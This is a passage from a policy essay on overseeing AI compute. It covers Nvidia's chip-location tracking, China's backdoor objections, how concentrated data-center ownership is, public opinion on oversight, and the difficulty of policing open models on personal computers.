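*Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that Nvidia made the change while both houses of Congress were investigating chip smuggling. Nvidia probably gave in to pressure rather than to argument. The change still weakens the chip industry's claim that such mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", a phrase that Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes from the Semiconductor Industry Association. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, but most of its early users volunteered, so it is less clear how well it would work on chips whose owners were trying to hide them.

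### China's objections and the rival supply of chips

China's government objected before any of these rules existed. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" of the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to Fortune (2025). The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and that unnamed American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies as mature, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors, but this was unlikely to reassure China's government because American lawmakers had already publicly proposed tracking.

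Beijing also objects to American law reaching into other countries. After BIS published the remote-access rule, China's foreign ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China has used gatekeepers itself, as when it had Apple remove WhatsApp from its Chinese store, so its complaint is mainly about who controls them.

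A former congressman argues in Townhall that restrictions will drive buyers elsewhere. In 1998, Congress put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded with satellites that contained no American parts and advertised them as free of American restrictions. The former congressman voted for the measure but now thinks it damaged the US satellite industry. He sees the same danger in the growth of the Chinese company Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

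The satellite case shows that buyers can organize alternatives to restricted products if the restrictions are burdensome enough. Huawei's sales are weaker evidence, because the United States doesn't let Nvidia sell its best chips in China, and the Chinese government wants companies there to buy Chinese chips. Those customers weren't choosing between a tracked Nvidia chip and an untracked Huawei chip. Sales in countries where companies can freely buy either would be much better evidence.

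### One percent of phones and one percent of computing power

If 1% of a billion phone owners get around a lock, it no longer restricts ten million phones. The app store still makes money, and the other 99% of owners are about as safe as before. A company that runs an app store can therefore ignore a small minority, largely regardless of who is in it.

For AI oversight, the amount of computing power owned by those who refuse matters far more than the number of people refusing. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The 71% averages about 14% per company, so if one such company stayed outside an agreement, inspectors would lose sight of about that share of the total. A refusal by a million hobbyists who together owned 0.1% would have almost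 no effect on the inspection of large training runs.

This concentration makes oversight much easier to impose. All five companies are American, so one government has legal power over the owners of most of the world's AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes concentrating chips in even fewer places, though it says this may not be politically feasible. It suggests, among other things, offering universities and small companies tax breaks or other support if they move their chips into large data centers. They would still own the chips but no longer keep them on site. This resembles a phone purchase more than most proposals do, because the people who accept the restriction get something in return.

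However, the companies that own AI chips are not always the ones using them. Most leading AI developers rent at least some of their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks only ownership. Epoch AI also thinks most AI computing power probably goes to customers other than the leading AI laboratories. Five companies could tell a government where most of the chips are, but the government would still need customer checks to learn who was using them.

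A small share of computing power outside oversight can also become more important over time. Suppose that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given AI capability every year. Someone with 1% of the amount needed today would have enough in less than seven years (2^6.6 ≈ 100) without buying another chip. Phone locks don't have this problem, because ten million unlocked phones don't become a greater threat to the app store just as years pass.

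### What the polls ask

In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. But people who support such rules may not support every way of enforcing them. In AP-NORC's 2021 poll, fewer than three in ten Americans accepted warrantless internet monitoring. If both results described the same population, at least half of Americans would want AI rules without accepting that kind of monitoring.

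Neither result shows what people think about checks on data centers, which fall between a general rule and a search of private messages. Opinions on scanning messages changed a lot with the wording, and most people have thought even less about AI chips. A better survey would randomly assign people to groups and describe a different kind of oversight to each. One group might read about a company that reports where its chips are, another about a cloud company that reports its customers' names, and a third about a home computer that reports what its owner asks an AI model. Comparing the groups' answers would be more useful than measuring support for any single proposal.

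### Personal computers that run open models

The maker of an open-weight AI model publishes the numbers that determine its behavior, so anyone can download the model and run it offline on a good personal computer. The US rules do not cover this use. The Chip Security Act leaves out chips that aren't for data centers, and the remote-access rule concerns large amounts of rented computing power.

A government that wanted to oversee such use would have to do so on people's own computers. It could require a lock that lets computers run only approved models, or a scanner that checks what people ask and what the models reply. People may tell a model on their own computer about an illness, a failing marriage or a plan to leave their job because nobody else can read what they say. A scanner would produce information that somebody could use against them, and that feature best explains why people refused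 earlier functions.

A lock would also take away the ability to run programs from anywhere, which owners of Windows PCs and Macs already have. Phones would be easier to restrict. Most iPhone owners could run only the models that Apple allowed in its store, and many might not notice what was missing.

Even very high compliance might not be enough on personal computers. If 99.99% of a billion machines obeyed a rule, 100,000 would not. Those machines would hardly matter if the danger came only from models that need thousands of chips, but they would matter a great deal if one person with one computer could do serious harm. Governments would then have a much stronger reason to push for control of personal computers, where people are least likely to accept it. Doctorow's warning about bans on frightening programs fits this case much better than it fits a data center.

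### Predictions that could turn out wrong

If the Chip Security Act becomes law and its checks stay in data centers, the public will hardly notice. The complaints will come from chipmakers, cloud companies and foreign governments. A boycott like the one against the Pentium III, widely supported by people who own no data-center chips, would refute this prediction.

Most foreign cloud companies will tolerate Fleet Intelligence as long as Nvidia's chips remain well ahead of untracked ones. This prediction would be wrong if companies outside China that could still buy Nvidia's newest chips moved, say, a tenth of their spending to untracked rivals within two years. That shift would count against the prediction only if prices and delivery times stayed about the same, since buyers might otherwise have switched for those reasons.

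If the US government went on to require chips that it could slow down or switch off remotely, friendly governments would object, as would China. They would ask for a share of the control or pay for alternatives. If they did neither and kept buying as many American chips as before, the difference between location checks and remote control would matter less than it seems to now.

If a government or software company announced that personal computers would by default block unapproved AI models or report what their owners typed, it would probably withdraw or weaken the plan before release, as Apple did with photo scanning and Microsoft with Recall. If owners had no way to refuse, the plan's survival alone wouldn't refute this prediction. But if the function stayed on for a year, owners knew about it, and few turned it off even though a setting made that easy, that would show people are much more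 willing to accept oversight at home than the earlier cases suggest.

Zittrain thought that a single catastrophe could make the public demand locked-down computers. A disaster that people blamed on a model in a large data center would probably increase support for checks on data centers much more than for checks on home computers. Pollsters could test this by asking the same questions before and after such a disaster, and an equal rise in support for both would refute it.
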